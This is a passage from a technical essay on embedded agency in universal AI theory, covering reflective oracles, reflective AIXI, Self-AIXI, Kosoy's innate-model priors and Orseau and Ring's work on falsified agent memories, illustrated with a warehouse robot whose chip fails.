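$$\lambda_T(1 \mid x) \;\le\; q \;\le\; 1 - \lambda_T(0 \mid x)$$

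Here λ is the probability that *T* outputs the given symbol. The oracle answers yes if *p* is below *q* and no if *p* is above *q*. If *p* equals *q*, it may answer at random.

The contrary program queries the oracle about whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2. If the oracle always returned yes, the program would always output 0, making the correct answer no. Always returning no fails too, because the program would then always output 1. If the oracle returned yes 30 percent of the time, the program would output 1 with probability 0.7, and the oracle would have to return yes every time. The oracle must therefore return yes with probability exactly 1/2. The program then outputs 1 half the time, so *q* is exactly 1/2 and the definition allows a random answer. The oracle gives the program's probabilities correctly without predicting any particular output.

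Another program can find *q* by repeated halving. It queries 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4 depending on the answer, and ten queries narrow *q* to within about a thousandth. If *q* is exactly 1/2, the first answer may be random, but the search still closes in on 1/2 from one side or the other. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) points out that the search uses only the description of *T* and never runs it, so it cannot get stuck in one of *T*'s loops.

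The oracle also assigns full output probabilities to programs that may loop forever. Suppose *T* outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.2 and otherwise never stops. The definition allows any *q* from 0.5 to 0.8, so the oracle divides the missing 0.3 between the two outputs arbitrarily. Once the oracle has completed an agent's hypotheses in this way, no missing probability is left to represent death, as with Solomonoff's rescaling.

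### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor used reflective oracles in 2015 to define a reflective version of AIXI. The agent's policy and its hypotheses about the environment are all programs with access to such an oracle.

Choosing an action takes some care. The agent can estimate the value of going left and of going right as precisely as it likes, but if the two values are equal, no finite precision will show that they are. Wyeth and colleagues describe a program that outputs "left" with probability

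$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\big[\,V(\text{left}) - V(\text{right}) + 1\,\big]$$

where the values lie between 0 and 1. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability exceeds 1/2. With values of 0.8 and 0.6, the probability is 0.6 and the answer is yes, so the agent goes left. If the values are equal, the answer may be random, but then either action is equally good.

The mixture must also belong to the class. To forecast the next symbol, a mixture divides its probability for the longer history by its probability for the history so far. If a program can only approximate the prior weights from below, its estimate of the divisor may keep rising, so the quotient may fall after it has risen. For a mixture over policies, Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with a program that has access to its own description. The program queries the oracle for the probability that the finished mixture gives to the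 history so far, and divides by that. The resulting mixture is in the class and dominates every policy in it, as the convergence proof requires.

The phrase "grain of truth" comes from game theory. Kalai and Lehrer showed in 1993 that if each player in an endlessly repeated game gives some weight to what the others actually do, the players come to play approximately a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody gains by changing strategy alone. Wyeth and colleagues say it took 22 years to find the first non-trivial class of strategies that meets this condition. One of their examples is matching pennies, where one player wins if two coins show the same side and the other wins if they differ. Each player wants to do the opposite of what the other predicts, much as the contrary program does the opposite of what is predicted for it, and the solution is again to randomise. Two reflective AIXIs in one warehouse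 can therefore each have the other among their hypotheses, which two ordinary AIXIs cannot.

Wyeth and Hutter consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach to embeddedness. Its hypothesis class includes its own behaviour, so they do not need the worst-case assumption they had to make for joint AIXI, that an adversary picks the agent's actions.

Reflective AIXI's formula still takes a maximum over every later action. Like AIXI, it can represent the puddle only through an environment that discards the chosen command and substitutes 0. The larger class does help if a technician installs new software. If that software is another reflective AIXI with a different reward, an environment program with access to the oracle can compute its choices exactly. But reflective AIXI, like AIXI, does not treat its own recorded actions as evidence, so it learns nothing about its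 chip from a run of zeros.

### What limit-computability provides

The first proof that reflective oracles exist used a fixed-point argument that did not show how to compute one. In 2016, Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein proved that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable. This means a program can produce estimates that converge to the oracle's probabilities, but it can't compute how far off its current estimates are. The estimates can rise and fall, unlike estimates from below, which never fall. For example, the estimated probability that the robot's next command is 0 might be 0.02 after a million steps and eventually converge to 0.97.

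Reflective AIXI therefore has what Wyeth and Hutter call a stochastic anytime algorithm, a randomised procedure that can be stopped at any point to give its best answer so far. No such algorithm is known for AIXI with an unlimited lifetime, unless nearly optimal actions are acceptable. The result for reflective AIXI does not limit how long the algorithm takes to reach an answer of a given quality. The convergence theorem also applies only to the exact mixture, not to the estimate the robot has when it must turn left or right.

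A physical robot that stops the procedure after a million steps is an ordinary computable process, apart from its coin tosses. An ideal Solomonoff predictor observing it from outside would include the robot among its hypotheses without any oracle. The robot is not that predictor, so the guarantee does not apply to the robot's predictions.

### Self-AIXI and one-step planning

In 2023 Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, defined an agent that is uncertain about its own policy. Self-AIXI has a mixture ξ over environments, as AIXI does, and a second mixture ζ over policies, which serves as its self-model. The agent then chooses

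$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a \; Q^{\zeta}_{\xi}(h, a)$$

where *Q* is the expected future reward if the agent takes action *a* now and behaves afterwards as ζ predicts. The maximum covers only the present action.

Suppose a charger worth 8 points lies three left turns away, and the self-model initially gives each later turn a probability of 1/2 of being left. Going left now is worth 8 × 1/4 = 2 points, and going right is worth nothing, so the robot goes left. Once the self-model has learned from past turns to give each later left turn a probability of 0.9, the value of going left rises to 8 × 0.81 = 6.48. With further learning it approaches 8, the value that AIXI finds at the start by searching through all sequences of turns, so self-prediction gradually replaces that search. In trials of computable approximations, the self-predicting agent outperformed the planning agent in three environments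 and equalled it in the other two.

The method can also get stuck on a worse choice. If going right gives 3 points immediately, the robot prefers it to the 2 points it expects from going left. It keeps going right, so it never updates its self-model to predict that it would follow a first left turn with two more. AIXI would have gone left and received 8 points.

Catt and colleagues prove that the value of Self-AIXI's policy approaches the value of AIXI's in expectation, under an assumption that excludes such cases. The assumption, which they call "sensible off-policy", is that the gap between the best achievable value and the value the self-model leads the agent to expect is, on average, not much larger after the worst choice of action than after the agent's usual one. If each cycle's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the last, the gap may be at most about 11 percent larger. In the charger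 example, the gap is 6 points after a first left turn, because the self-model leads the agent to expect only 2 of the possible 8. Catt and colleagues conjectured that the assumption holds except for some exotic classes, but Meulemans and colleagues report that it fails for Solomonoff mixtures.

The theorem also assumes that Self-AIXI's policy is in its own policy class. Adding the missing policy to the class does not guarantee this, because the addition changes the mixture, which changes the expected values and can therefore change the policy. Meulemans and colleagues describe the same circularity for two players who each add the other's strategy. Catt and colleagues left open which rich classes satisfy the assumption, and Wyeth and colleagues provided one in 2025 using reflective oracles.

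Self-AIXI handles the puddle better than its predecessors. Suppose the wet chip outputs 0 for ten cycles before it dries out, and the robot has had two such accidents. A policy hypothesis that includes the rule "after a puddle, output 0" is 15 bits longer than its rival, under which the commands in those cycles are coin tosses. The 20 zeros favour the longer hypothesis by 20 bits, so it is ahead by 5 bits, or 32 to 1. The robot has learned that a physical event changes its policy. It uses this self-model to value its future, so its plans will take the change into account.

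But the robot had to learn this from its own accidents, because other robots' accidents are percepts, and in Self-AIXI percepts never change the relative weights of the policy hypotheses. If the first puddle ruins the chip permanently, the robot learns this too late to prevent the damage.

Despite the fault, the self-model still converges on the robot's actual behaviour if the class contains the policy "choose as Self-AIXI does until the puddle, then output 0". But the proof that Self-AIXI comes to perform as well as AIXI does not apply, because it assumes that the agent always takes the action with the highest value, which a robot with a wet chip does not do.

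### Whole universes as hypotheses

Meulemans and colleagues replace the two mixtures with a single one, ρ, whose hypotheses are universes. A universe λ gives a probability to the entire history of actions and percepts. Joint AIXI has hypotheses of this kind too, but its class may not contain the universe that it inhabits. From ρ they derive two predictors. The environment model predicts the next percept once the action is known, by the same formula as joint AIXI. The self-model predicts the agent's next action *a* from the history *h*:

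$$\rho(a \mid h) = \sum_\lambda w(\lambda \mid h)\,\lambda(a \mid h)$$

Both use the same weights *w*, which the agent updates after every action and again after every percept.

They prove that if ρ dominates the true universe, both predictors converge with probability 1 to the true probabilities of statements about the whole infinite future, including the agent's own actions. The theorem allows any policy, so it also covers a machine that does not act as designed, provided that the universe containing the faulty machine is in the class. With the new prior, the robot can learn from the record of commands that heat had scrambled, which taught AIXI nothing. If the robot keeps making hot trips, its self-model will come to predict a random choice on each of them.

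With a Solomonoff prior over universes, the usual bound on total prediction loss applies to the warehouse and the robot together. The bound depends on the length of the shortest program that computes both.

The true universe includes the robot's actions, which depend on its prior. The shelves in the warehouse are the same whatever the robot believes about them, but a designer who changes the prior may change the robot's policy, and with it the universe that the prior has to contain. The designer therefore cannot fix the true universe first and then check that the prior gives it positive weight.

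An agent with a joint prior can also learn about its own policy from other robots' accidents, much as one rule for eleven memories could let the robot learn about the furnace. Suppose ten robots of the same make have output only zeros after driving through water, and describing a universe that exempts the observer's chip takes 20 more bits than describing one that does not. The self-model then predicts that the robot will output zeros after driving through a puddle, even if it has never touched one. This comes close to passing the test, but it depends on which universe has the shorter description. The convergence theorem does not guarantee the result, because it does not cover puddles that the robot never enters.

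### The reflective universal inductor

All this requires a class of universes that includes the agent. Meulemans and colleagues construct one such class with reflective oracles and another with their own reflective universal inductor. A reflective oracle answers questions about any program that uses it, whereas the inductor's oracle answers only whether the mixture ρ gives the next bit a probability greater than *p*. As with a reflective oracle, the answer may be random when the probability is exactly *p*. The mixture ranges over programs that may query the oracle, so the oracle's answers help to determine the mixture they describe. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a consistent set of answers exists for every suitable prior, but they do not know whether there is only one.

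The inductor is closer to Solomonoff's original method in how it treats programs that never finish. It leaves their missing probability out of the mixture, whereas a reflective oracle would assign it to 0 or 1. A hypothesis whose output stops when the baler crushes the robot therefore still represents an end to the output, with no further bits filled in.

In this construction, before a program outputs each bit, it must compute a limit on the number of oracle queries it will make, and then stay within that limit. An agent that plans over an infinite future cannot do this, so the construction only works for agents that look a fixed number of steps ahead. All agents that share the oracle must also share one prior. Reflective oracles have neither restriction, and Meulemans and colleagues leave combining the advantages of the two approaches to future work.

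For either class, the mixture's predictions converge in every universe in that class, but an agent may predict its own malfunction correctly and still plan badly.

### Knowing about a fault and planning for it

Meulemans and colleagues define two kinds of planner. The embedded best response takes the environment model from ρ, ignores the self-model, and finds the policy with the highest value in that environment model. The one-step planner maximises over the present action only and uses the self-model to predict its later actions, as Self-AIXI does.

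The puddle example again has ten cycles. The shortcut earns 3 in the first cycle, and ordinary driving earns 1 per cycle. Suppose ρ gives weight 0.9 to a universe in which the puddle permanently ruins the chip and 0.1 to one in which the chip survives. The record contains what the chip actually sends.

The one-step planner's self-model assigns probability 0.9 to standing still for nine cycles. The planner therefore values the shortcut at 3 + 0.1 × 9 = 3.9 and takes the dry route.

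The embedded best response evaluates driving in the second cycle. The robot never sends that command in the universe with the ruined chip, so conditioning on it removes that universe from the mixture, leaving only the one in which the chip survived and driving earns its reward. The planner therefore values the shortcut at 3 + 9 = 12 and sends the robot through the puddle. It would do the same even if ρ gave the ruined chip a weight of 0.999. The self-model predicts the zeros correctly, but the planner treats a planned drive command as evidence that the chip will work.

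Meulemans and colleagues observe that their agents act as if their actions decided which universe they live in. This lets an agent cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. At the puddle it makes the agent reckless, because the agent counts an action as good news even though it won't be able to carry it out. They also mention a causal version, in which planned actions don't change the weights. That planner would keep the weight of 0.9 on the ruined chip, but its plans could still include a command to drive that the chip could never send. Both planners resemble what Everitt and colleagues call the ignorant agent, which assumes that its present policy will make all later choices, whatever happens to it.

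If the record showed the planner's choice before the fault, the ruined chip would correspond to a universe in which the robot chooses to drive and sees itself stand still. Planning to drive would no longer be evidence against that universe, and the shortcut would be worth 3.9 to the embedded best response too.

One-step planning handles the puddle correctly, but it also left Self-AIXI stuck at 3 points when 8 were available. Meulemans and colleagues generalise it to agents that maximise over the next *k* actions and use the self-model to predict the later ones. They prove, without the "sensible off-policy" assumption, that if *k* grows without limit, the agents' policies become nearly optimal by their own beliefs. At the puddle, though, even two steps are too many, because the second is the command to drive, and maximising over it raises the value of the shortcut from 3.9 to 12. The self-model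 helps the agent foresee a change of policy only at the steps where the planner relies on it, and the optimality result for growing *k* pushes those steps ever further into the future.

### Unlimited computation

The definitions of all these agents assume unlimited computation. Self-AIXI is incomputable if its class of environments is universal. A program for the reflective universal inductor can make only a limited number of queries per bit, but it can compute for any length of time between queries.

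For this reason, Wyeth and Hutter consider it unclear how reflective AIXI would treat recursive self-improvement, in which an agent makes itself more capable and uses the gain to improve itself further. A faster processor would let the warehouse robot search more plans before each turn, and so change its policy. The exact reflective AIXI would gain nothing from a faster processor, because its definition assumes that it completes every calculation before it acts. Its hypotheses can include other robots that think faster after an upgrade or more slowly in the heat, but the formula it uses to choose actions doesn't represent such changes in its own thinking.

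## Starting with a belief about one's own machine

The convergence argument assumes that the agent updates correctly. A physical agent cannot wait for evidence that it does, because it already relies on its hardware to weigh the first piece of evidence. It therefore needs some belief about its machine before any data arrive. Without one, it has no reason to think that the numbers in its memory are related to what it once saw. But if it holds that belief with certainty, no evidence can correct it.

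### The innate model

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher who then posted on LessWrong as Squark, proposed several versions of a starting belief that evidence can overturn. She began with Orseau and Ring's framework, in which the environment computes the agent. In *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories*, she judged this framework too general unless something constrains ρ, the distribution that determines what the agent becomes. She constrained it with an innate model, a tentative description of the agent's machine and perhaps of the machine's surroundings.

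Kosoy represents the universe as a sequence of states, each encoded by a natural number. The simplest innate model only restricts which state may follow which. For the warehouse robot, it might require every memory cell to hold whatever the program last wrote there, while the registers behind the camera may take any value. A richer model gives a probability for every change of state, including the movements of boxes and forklifts, or gives the laws of change and leaves the initial conditions open. Because the model identifies the robot's registers, it already contains the bridge rule, as Kosoy pointed out in a comment on *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*

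Her first version, posted by April 2013, conditions the Solomonoff prior on the innate model being true for the first *t* steps. (This *t* is unrelated to AIXItl's time limit.) She calls the result a quasi-Solomonoff distribution. If the model only restricts changes of state, any hypothesis that breaks it within those steps gets zero weight. She defines the agent's program as the one on the machine at step *t*, so the earlier steps act as an imagined training period in which the machine always worked.

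Giving a hypothesis a weight of zero looks dangerous, because no evidence can raise it. A commenter called glomerulus made this point under Bensinger's *Bridge Collapse* (2014). Bensinger replied that an AI's hypothesis space may still have to be narrower than a human's, because people must be able to check the prior before they switch the AI on.

In Kosoy's first version, the zeros do limited harm. Suppose that *t* is 1,000 and that the robot's memory has failed in the heat since it left the factory. The true hypothesis has zero weight if it implies a failure in the first 1,000 steps. But another hypothesis, in which the fault began at step 1,001, makes the same predictions from then on. It needs about ten extra bits to specify the step, plus a constant number for the exception. The robot can therefore learn that heat corrupts its memory, although it will always believe that this never happened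 before step 1,001.

### Trust as a matter of degree

In February 2014, *Intelligence Metrics with Naturalized Induction using UDT* replaced the sharp cut-off with a gradual one. Kosoy argued there that a designer cannot start with no confidence at all in the innate model, because nobody can program a machine without at least a guess at how it works. She gives each hypothesis *H* the weight

$$Q_S(H) = 2^{-L(H)}\left(1 - e^{-t(H)/t}\right)$$

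*L*(*H*) is the length of *H* in bits, and *t*(*H*) is the number of steps for which *H* stays compatible with the innate model. The positive number *t* is the timescale over which the designer expects the innate model to hold. The first factor is Solomonoff's. The second is close to 1 if *H* respects the innate model for much longer than *t*, and close to 0 if *H* breaks it early. With *t* = 1,000, the second factor has these effects:

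| Steps before *H* breaks the innate model | Second factor | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | infinite |
| 1 | 0.0010 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 6.7 |
| 100 | 0.095 | 3.4 |
| 1,000 | 0.632 | 0.7 |
| 5,000 | 0.993 | 0.01 |
| never | 1 | 0 |

If the robot's memory first fails at step 500, the second factor reduces the true hypothesis's weight by only 1.3 bits. The robot starts out mildly inclined to trust its memory, but a single failed read can outweigh this.

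The penalty is just as mild for absurd hypotheses. A commenter imagined a hypothesis on which the universe is the sequence 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, numbered so that its first state agrees with the innate model. It breaks the model after one step, but it is far shorter than any realistic description of the world. Suppose it takes 20 bits, while the true hypothesis takes 200 bits and never breaks the model. The false hypothesis then has a weight of about 2^−30 and the true one 2^−200, so the false one is 170 bits ahead before any other evidence comes in. The commenter asked how the agent could ever show that the false hypothesis was wrong.

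Kosoy answered that *t* has to be large enough for the agent to function, and that a sufficiently large *t* suppresses every hypothesis that breaks the model early, even the simplest. But the required *t* may be enormous. A hypothesis that breaks the model after one step is penalized by about log₂ *t* bits, so doubling *t* adds only one bit to the penalty. To cancel a 180-bit difference in length, *t* would have to be about 2^180, or 10⁵⁴ steps, which would take roughly 5 × 10³⁷ years at a billion steps per second.

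Such a large *t* would also make true facts about the machine harder to discover. The hypothesis that the memory first fails at step 500 would now lose about 171 bits instead of 1.3. At the average rate from the earlier faulty-read example, the robot would need about 8,400 more reads to make up the difference.

Ordinary evidence can remove many absurd hypotheses without help from *t*. If the counting sequence implies the wrong camera picture, the agent can rule it out by looking around the warehouse. The commenter objected that a hypothesis is untestable without a bridge rule, and that a huge look-up table could link the counting sequence to any observations at all. Kosoy replied that each hypothesis must describe the universe in the innate model's terms. Its length therefore includes both the physics and the bridge rule, so a huge look-up table would make the counting-sequence hypothesis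 much longer and lower its prior probability.

The commenter also worried about an agent whose innate model is classical physics. Quantum mechanics describes the world in such a different format that it would seem to contradict the model at once. According to Kosoy, the agent would arrive at a hypothesis that combines quantum mechanics with a theory of how classical histories emerge from it. This hypothesis reproduces the machine's classical behaviour, so it stays compatible with the innate model for a long time.

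Evidence helps less against a hypothesis that gets the camera picture right but implies that the robot's memory or reasoning doesn't work, because the robot has to use that same memory and reasoning to reject it. Rejecting such a hypothesis therefore has to depend mainly on the second factor, and Kosoy offered a conjecture about how large *t* must be.

### The critical timescale

The formula is part of a measure of intelligence. It assigns each program the utility one should expect, under the weights *Q*ₛ, from loading it into the machine. Kosoy describes this as the value of an answer to the question "what should I program into my robot?" She based the calculation on updateless decision theory, the "UDT" of her title, which evaluates a way of acting before any evidence comes in. The program runs on the machine in the hypothesis, so its calculations take time and have side effects, and any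 errors the machine makes count against the program. Kosoy therefore does not assume that the agent updates correctly.

Kosoy reasoned that an agent can build on what it already knows if *t* is high, but not if *t* is low: "if I cannot trust my mind at all, I cannot deduce anything". She conjectured that knowledge begins to accumulate at a critical value of *t*, and that a program's score changes abruptly there, as water does when it freezes. Since she wanted to build in as little as possible, she suggested setting *t* to this value.

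A toy calculation makes a threshold plausible. Suppose the robot relies on each stored conclusion with probability *p*, and each one it relies on leads to two more. Each conclusion then leads to 2*p* others on average. Chains of reasoning die out if *p* is 0.4 but can keep growing if *p* is 0.6. Nobody has derived such a threshold from Kosoy's formula or calculated the critical *t* for any machine.

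A suitable *t* cannot make up for an innate model that leaves out something important. Kosoy advises designers to include the machine's possible destruction in this model, although that leaves the agent's observations after that point undefined. If the innate model describes a machine that always keeps running, nobody can predict how the agent will react when it discovers that it can die. It might conclude, for example, that a "ghost" of the machine will go on and behave at random. Kosoy calls this the "weak anvil problem" because the agent can at least discover its mortality.

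### Losing trust after an early violation

In March 2014, Kosoy raised a more serious objection to her own formula. Suppose the robot finds conclusive evidence that one of its memory cells broke the innate model at step 3. Hypotheses on which the machine has always worked are now out. Consider two of the survivors. On *H*₁ the cell flipped once and the machine has worked ever since, while on *H*₂ the machine has been unreliable from that moment on. Both first break the model at step 3, so they have the same second factor. After data *D*, their odds are

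$$\frac{w(H_1 \mid D)}{w(H_2 \mid D)} = \frac{2^{-L(H_1)}\,(1-e^{-3/t})}{2^{-L(H_2)}\,(1-e^{-3/t})}\cdot\frac{H_1(D)}{H_2(D)} = 2^{L(H_2)-L(H_1)}\cdot\frac{H_1(D)}{H_2(D)}$$

The second factor cancels, whatever the value of *t*. It depends only on when the first violation happens, so a hypothesis is penalised as much for a single flipped bit as for a complete breakdown. In the formula, only its length and the data can now favour the hypothesis that the machine mostly works. Kosoy concluded that the agent has no reason left to trust its own mind. She compared the agent to a Boltzmann brain, an imaginary brain that forms by chance out of disorder, with memories of things that never happened.

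The factor would also cancel if the violation came at step three million, but the consequences would be milder. Any hypothesis that remained would have reproduced the innate model for three million steps, and most short programs that can do this will probably predict that the machine keeps working afterwards, apart from the fault. A hypothesis that only had to reproduce three steps may contain none of the machine's regularities.

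The danger is greatest if the innate model is too detailed. In Kosoy's example, the model describes the agent as a human brain, down to the level of particle physics. The agent then discovers that it is a computer simulation that includes nothing smaller than molecules. Its thoughts may proceed just as they would in a biological brain, but the simulation has violated the model from very early on, so the agent stops trusting those thoughts.

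The warehouse robot would have the same problem if its innate model gave the exact charge on every transistor. Real chips never match such a model exactly, even when nearly every bit is correct. A model that described only the bits would not be violated until a bit flipped. This counts against Kosoy's advice in *Intelligence Metrics and Decision Theories* to put as much information about the universe as possible into the model.

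Bensinger writes that designers around 1900 might have made a similar mistake by thinking it safe to build an AI that can only think in terms of configurations of atoms. In the same thread, V_V was more hopeful about false starting assumptions. V_V argued that humans begin with an intuitive belief that mind and matter are separate, and that many revise it. Even people who say they believe in souls understand that drugs and head injuries change how a person thinks. The comparison favours a loose innate model, since a person who gives up the belief in a separate mind still trusts their memory.

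### An ideal machine and a physical one

Kosoy's solution of March 2014 was to stop treating the innate model as a claim about the physical world. The new version has two universes. In the ideal universe *X*, the machine obeys the innate model *N* without exception, and no anvil can touch it. In the physical universe *Y*, the machine is an ordinary object that can break. The score of a program *q* is

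$$I(q) = \mathbf{E}_T\Big[\,\mathbf{E}_D\big[\,\mathbf{E}_L[\,U(Y_D) \mid Q(X_T) = q\,]\,\big]\;\Big|\;N\,\Big]$$

Here *T* is a program that generates the ideal universe, *D* is one that generates the physical universe, and *U* is the utility of what happens in the physical universe. *Q*(*X*_T) is the program the ideal machine runs. Both *T* and *D* have Solomonoff weights, but only *T* has to respect *N*. **E**_L averages over logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about mathematical facts one has not yet worked out.

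The two universes are connected in the way two calculators are, with no signal passing between them. If a perfect calculator gives 56 for 7 × 8, a worn one probably does too, because both carry out the same calculation. In Kosoy's formula, *T* also approximately models the process that puts programs into physical machines, so assuming that the ideal machine runs *q* gives information about what its imperfect copies run.

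There is no longer a parameter *t* or a problem with early violations. The hypothesis that the robot's memory failed at step 3 is about *Y*, and the prior penalizes it only for the bits needed to describe the failure. It doesn't affect *N*, which describes only *X*.

Suppose one program stores each box count once, and another stores it three times and uses the majority value. On the ideal machine, both work perfectly, but the second is slower. In a physical universe where one read in 100 fails independently, the first program gets the wrong number that often, while the second gets a wrong majority at most about 3 times in 10,000. The formula gives the second program a higher score if the extra accuracy is worth the time, even though the innate model does not include faults.

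The new version makes utility harder to define. In the earlier version, a designer could use the terms of the innate model to state what the agent should value. Now the utility function has to apply to every computable physical universe, including those with nothing like a box or a shelf. Kosoy sketched a solution for an agent that values certain patterns in the Game of Life. The designer chooses a fixed way to decode any universe into a grid of cells, applies the original utility function to the cells that obey the rules of the game, and adds a separate rule for those that don't.

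Like Orseau and Ring's equation, the formula evaluates a program from outside. It gives a higher score to a program that copes with bad memory, but it does not specify how the program would discover that its memory is bad.

### When the environment writes the memory

Storing a number three times works if only one copy changes, but the environment may be able to change much more. Bensinger gives the example of a pill that erases the agent's memories, a change that he says a Cartesian agent cannot represent.

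Orseau and Ring, in *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents* (2012), study the extreme case, in which the environment supplies the agent's entire memory at each step. This memory is a complete history of actions and observations, and it may be false. The agent acts on it as if it were true. The agent has unlimited computing power, and the environment cannot change its program. Can such an agent find out that its memory is false?

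An agent can sometimes detect a false record in its own memory. If its policy always picks the same action after the same history, it can work out what it would have done at each point and compare this with the record. Suppose the robot's program orders new stock whenever it counts fewer than 20 boxes. If its memory shows a count of 76 followed by an order, this proves that the record is false, because the program would not have ordered stock at 76. But if the flipped bit had changed 12 to 13, the robot would not notice, because it would have ordered stock at either count. The agent can detect a false observation this way only if the true one would have led to a different action.

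Orseau and Ring prove that an environment can evade the check indefinitely. For example, it can let the memory grow by ten entries, delete the last five, change the last remaining observation, and start again. After 1,000 steps, the environment has altered the memory 100 times, and the agent remembers only 500 steps. The agent notices nothing, because every recorded action is one it would have taken. The environment can also use this method to test how the agent reacts to different observations at what seems to the agent to be the same moment.

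With a trustworthy clock, the agent could detect missing steps, but the environment can also replace the whole history with another of the right length. Orseau and Ring describe an agent that only wants to predict its observations. In a world where every observation is 0, or one where every observation is 1, its behaviour eventually becomes simple enough for the environment to compute. The environment can then switch between the two histories at every step, so that the agent remembers only zeros at one step and only ones at the next. Each history matches both the clock and the agent's policy.

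Orseau and Ring expect the same trick to work on AIXI, because AIXI stops exploring in some environments and then becomes predictable. Encrypting the memory would help at best in environments that let the agent write to its own memory. They also argue that an agent whose goal is to gain knowledge is harder to deceive. Such an agent eventually tries every action that could distinguish two environments, so no environment can keep predicting what it will do, and an environment could make only finitely many changes without contradicting the agent's policy. Orseau and Ring do not fully prove these three claims, and they point out that proving the last would also require showing that an environment cannot build a convincing false history by some simple transformation of the true one.

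### Why a reliable policy may need a coin

An agent that cannot trust its memory may do better by acting at random. Orseau and Ring prove this with a small environment. At the second step, the environment records the agent's action, then resets the agent's memory to its state before that action. From then on, the agent earns a reward of 1 if it takes an action different from the recorded one. Otherwise, it earns nothing and the environment resets its memory again.

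An agent with a deterministic policy always does the same thing in the same memory state, so it repeats the action forever and never earns a reward. With two possible actions, an agent that tosses a coin earns 1/2 per step on average. AIXI is deterministic, and its perfect updating doesn't help here because its memory contains no record of its earlier attempts.

Randomness makes the record harder to check. If the robot tosses a coin at each junction, both "left" and "right" fit its policy, so it can't detect a false memory by comparing the recorded turn with that policy. Orseau and Ring leave open how a randomising agent could check its history.

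They also ask how an agent that knows its memory may be false should interpret it. Such an agent doesn't even know how many steps have passed. For an agent that only observes, they propose to give a memory state *m* the probability

$$\overset{*}{\rho}(m) = \sum_q w_q\,\frac{1}{\Gamma}\sum_{t\,:\,U(q)_t = m} \gamma_t$$

*q* ranges over environment programs with prior weights *w*_q, and *U*(*q*)ₜ is the memory state that *q* produces at step *t*. The discount γₜ gives less weight to later steps, and Γ is the sum of the discounts. A program gains weight if it produces *m* early or often.

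The choice of discount affects how far the agent trusts its memory. One of Orseau and Ring's programs lists all possible memory states in turn and eventually produces the robot's present memory, *m*, but only by accident, and nothing in that memory would be true. If the memory holds a million bits, the program takes something like 2^1,000,000 steps to reach it. With a discount that falls as 1/*t*², the program then contributes almost nothing to the probability of *m*.

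Orseau and Ring also consider γₜ = 2^−*K*(*t*), which discounts a step by the number of bits needed to specify it. Suppose 200 bits specify the warehouse and 12 more specify the present step. Those 212 bits generate the robot's memory, so they also determine its position in the list. The listing program's discount is therefore about 2^−212, and its contribution is within a constant factor of the real warehouse's. Under this discount, an orderly memory is only limited evidence that the events in it happened. Orseau and Ring suspect that there may be "no perfect, canonical way" to assign these probabilities.

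An agent that acts has a further difficulty, because to infer its past it needs to know what it would have done, which depends on what it would have inferred then. Orseau and Ring avoid this regress by averaging over all possible sequences of past actions.

### What redundant records can expose

Most faults in real machines are less adversarial than these environments. If a robot stores a number twice and one copy changes, the mismatch shows that one is wrong. A third copy usually shows which.

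Extra copies don't help against a fault that changes all of them in the same way. Suppose that in one read out of 1,000, heat has flipped the same bit in every copy. Every copy then reads 76, and the robot accepts it. Even with a thousand copies, the error rate would still be about one in 1,000. Copies also don't help if the robot miscounted the boxes, because they would all store the same wrong count.

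The robot can detect both errors by using a different kind of record. It first discovered its faulty reads by recounting the boxes, a record that the heat did not affect. It could also write its counts on a blackboard. However, a commenter on *how to disentangle the past and the future* pointed out that an agent needs at least a little internal memory to act on what it reads, unless reading and acting are a single step. If the robot reads 12 from the blackboard and heat changes it to 76 on the way to the planning circuit, the robot will act on the wrong number even though the blackboard is correct.

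Errors in the updating itself can be harder to detect than errors in memory. The robot described earlier needed about 2,000 reads to learn that its fault rate was one in 100 instead of one in 1,000. If its processor randomly skips one update in ten, evidence accumulates 10 percent more slowly and the robot needs about 2,200 reads. If the processor instead skips only the updates for failed reads, because the large numbers overflow a register, the robot loses all the evidence against the lower fault rate. The 1,980 good reads among the first 2,000 each count slightly in favour of that rate, so the false belief's lead grows from 40 bits to about 66.

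On average, the robot grows more confident of the falsehood if the processor skips more than about 61 percent of failed reads.

Running the calculation again on the same processor would give the same wrong result. A second processor with a different design would calculate that the two hypotheses are about equally likely after 2,000 reads. The disagreement would show that at least one processor is wrong, if the circuit that compares their results works. The designers could find out which by running a test sequence whose correct answer they already know.

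If the environment can also change the agent's program, even the check on past actions becomes unreliable. Orseau and Ring note that the agent could then no longer tell whether it had taken a recorded action, because it may have been running a different program at the time. Suppose a technician replaced the robot's software last week, and the new program orders stock when the count falls below 20 boxes, while the old one ordered below 10. A record from before the replacement shows a count of 12 and no order. The robot's check would mark this true record as false, because the new program would have ordered stock.

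## Whether the agent will run the tests that would correct it

Even a robot with sound memory and exact updating can correct a false belief only if it sees evidence against it. The robot finds some of this evidence during ordinary work, like the mismatched box counts. Other evidence appears only after it does something unusual, such as opening its own service panel, and the convergence theorem doesn't guarantee that the robot will do this.

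### Learning on the path taken

For AIXI, the guarantee about values covers only the policy it follows:

$$V_\xi^{\pi}(h) - V_\mu^{\pi}(h) \to 0$$

Here π is that policy, μ is the true environment, and *V* is the expected future reward after the history *h*. Both terms use the same π, so the agent may stay wrong about every other policy.

If two hypotheses disagree only about what happens when the robot opens its panel, a million ordinary trips leave their odds where they started.

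An agent may also try an action and give up on it too early. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) describe an example with two actions. One always earns 1/2. The other earns nothing until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but the agent assigns probability 1/2 to it never earning anything. Each step's reward counts 0.9 times as much as the previous step's. Trying the uncertain action at the start is worth 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it, so a Bayesian agent experiments. But if it tries the action at step 100 and earns nothing, the probability that the action will ever earn anything drops to 1/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so the agent never tries again. If the uncertain action is a broken self-test that a technician repairs at step 200, the agent will not find out that it now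 works.

### A prior that forbids deviation

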